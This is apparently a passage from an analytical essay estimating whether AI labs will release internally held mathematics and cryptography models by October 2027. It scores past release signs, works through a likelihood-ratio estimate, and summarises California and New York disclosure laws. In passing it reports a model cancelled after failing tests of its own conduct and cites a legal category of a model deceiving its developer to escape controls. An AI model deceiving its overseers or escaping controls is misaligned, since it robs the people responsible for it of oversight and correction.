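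The private models also seem close to one another in capability, since two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses. A third developer may find them next, as the two companies acknowledged when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Open-weight models trail the best public models by about four months on average and must be further behind the private ones, but secrecy can still protect people for only a limited time.

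### The case against

Developers built filters for hacking in weeks, but nobody has shown that they can make a model honest by a set date. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra quickly, but that may have been possible only because it didn't aim for a large increase in ability. If the employees are right that control gets harder as models improve, the next replacement could take much longer.

The cryptography models could stay unreleased even longer if their developers hold them until the weak methods are out of use. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong, and still don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Hospitals, banks and governments with older equipment will probably take years. In 2024, OpenAI hoped that banks would stop accepting voices as proof of identity, a similar condition that other people had to meet, and Voice Engine is still restricted.

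The US government has also become more involved, and it helped decide what the companies would disclose and when. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. But the joint statement announced no pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Earlier government interventions delayed GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 only briefly, but those were finished products. Officials may accept a longer delay for a model that customers have never had.

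Developers can earn money from a model that stays internal by selling its results. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer would submit a problem, the developer would run the model and screen its output, and the customer would receive a proof, a repaired program or a design. Because customers would never write to the model directly, they would have little chance to jailbreak it or to collect enough of its output to train a copy.

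OpenAI's 722 papers are a free version of such a service, because anyone can use a theorem without access to the model that proved it. The service may extend to other fields. According to 凤凰网, Altman said in November that the same ability was helping to design new materials and turbines.

The arrangement suits work that the customer can check. A Lean proof is easy to check, but a turbine has to be built and tested, and strategic advice may never be checkable. The customer must also reveal the problem to a company that could become a competitor. Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over the drafts he had put into Codex has probably made some scientists more reluctant to do that. A service in which the developer approves each question is also not general availability. The clearest sign that a developer has chosen this option will be that results keep appearing while model releases stop.

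The case for release seems stronger for mathematics. OpenAI has said it wants to release the model, the price is manageable, and most theorems are harmless. The full ability to attack cryptography will probably stay restricted, so the most likely product is a successor with most of the model's mathematical skill and strict limits on a few subjects.

### Signs to watch

Some signs have gone with release in the past more reliably than others. The table scores each against the earlier episodes.

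| Sign | Record | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer says it intends to release the model or its ability | 10 of 11 came out within 400 days, against 2 of 9 without such a statement | OpenAI has said so about its mathematics model |
| Chosen outsiders can already use the model | GPT-2, GPT-4's image input, Sora, o3, Mythos Preview and Astra came out; Voice Engine's copying feature did not | No public sign of it |
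| The developer can fence off the dangerous part | Sora, GPT-4o voice, Mythos Preview and Astra came out within 298 days; of the parts held back, only video of real people later reached ordinary users | Possible for most subjects, hard for cryptography |
| The developer gives a date | o3, the open-weight model, GPT-4o voice and Claude 3.5 Opus all missed theirs, and all came out in some form | Only Altman's "soon" |
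| The model fails tests of its own conduct | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor within two months | Anonymous accounts from staff |
| The government intervenes | GPT-5.6 came out after a period with trusted partners; Fable 5 returned after 19 days | Yes, over cryptography |

The first sign, a stated plan to release the model, separates the past cases best. The exceptions are Llama 4 Behemoth, which had a plan but failed to appear, and GPT-2 and MusicLM, which appeared within 400 days without one. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Altman said he wasn't sure how or when OpenAI would release the creative-writing model. The table counts this as no plan, but he may have meant that the model would come out eventually.

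Outside access would be the most useful new sign, because it costs the developer money and is hard to fake. If OpenAI gave the mathematics model to a few hundred academics, that would show it was confident enough in the model to let strangers use it and could afford to run it for them. A price list is less informative. OpenAI had one for its voice-copying model in March 2024 but did not release the model widely at the time.

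### A worked estimate

The record can give a rough probability that OpenAI's mathematics model, or a successor that plausibly matches it, will be generally available by October 13, 2027, 400 days after the model was first shown.

Twelve of the 20 past models came out within 400 days. This model had already gone unreleased for 88 days, so the comparison excludes the two that came out sooner than that, Mythos Preview and Astra. Of the remaining 18, ten came out within 400 days and eight did not. The starting probability is 10/18, or 56 per cent, and the starting odds are 10 to 8, or 1.25.

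Each sign then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears before a timely release divided by how often it appears otherwise:

new odds = starting odds × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2

The first sign is OpenAI's statement that it is working on a release. Developers had made such a statement about eight of the ten models that came out in time and one of the eight that didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.125, or 6.4, which raises the odds of a timely release to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

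The second sign is the report that employees doubt their company can release its strongest models safely. Past cases don't show how often such reports appear, so the numbers here are a judgement. If such a report would appear before 30 per cent of timely releases and in 75 per cent of other cases, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, which lowers the odds of a timely release to 3.2 to 1 and the probability to 76 per cent.

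Other reasonable values change the answer a lot. Moving the creative-writing model into the group with a stated plan halves the first ratio to 3.2, and a reader who thinks any company would promise a responsible release might set it at 1.5. For the second sign, a reader who ignores anonymous sources would use 1. A reader who expects such reports before 10 per cent of timely releases and in 80 per cent of the other cases would use 0.125.

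| Weight given to OpenAI's statement | Ignore the staff reports (1) | Moderate weight (0.4) | Heavy weight (0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the record (6.4) | 89% | 76% | 50% |
| One case reclassified (3.2) | 80% | 62% | 33% |
| Almost none (1.5) | 65% | 43% | 19% |

The middle of the table, around 60 per cent, is easier to defend than the top left corner. The ratio of 6.4 depends on one model, Behemoth, and on classifying old announcements after their outcomes were known. OpenAI also made its statement seven weeks before Mills's report. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two signs are independent given the outcome, but OpenAI may have written "responsibly" because employees were worried.

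A model released on time might still disappoint mathematicians. The historical rate counts as releases the weakened o3 and successors that nobody outside the companies could confirm were as capable as the models announced. Under each set of assumptions, the chance that the public gets the full ability by October 2027 is therefore lower than the figure given.

### What disclosure laws will reveal

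California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers internal models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The public can't request these summaries. Developers don't have to publish a report on a particular model until they offer it to others.

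Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Much of the behaviour that Mills's sources described came from internal tests and might not have to be reported. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of incidents, with identifying details removed. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may reveal more than the required reports do.

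New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

Neither law requires a company to announce that it has trained a new model, publish the model's test scores or say when customers will get it. Companies sometimes volunteer some of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the internal deployment of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI published it on the day the model went on sale.
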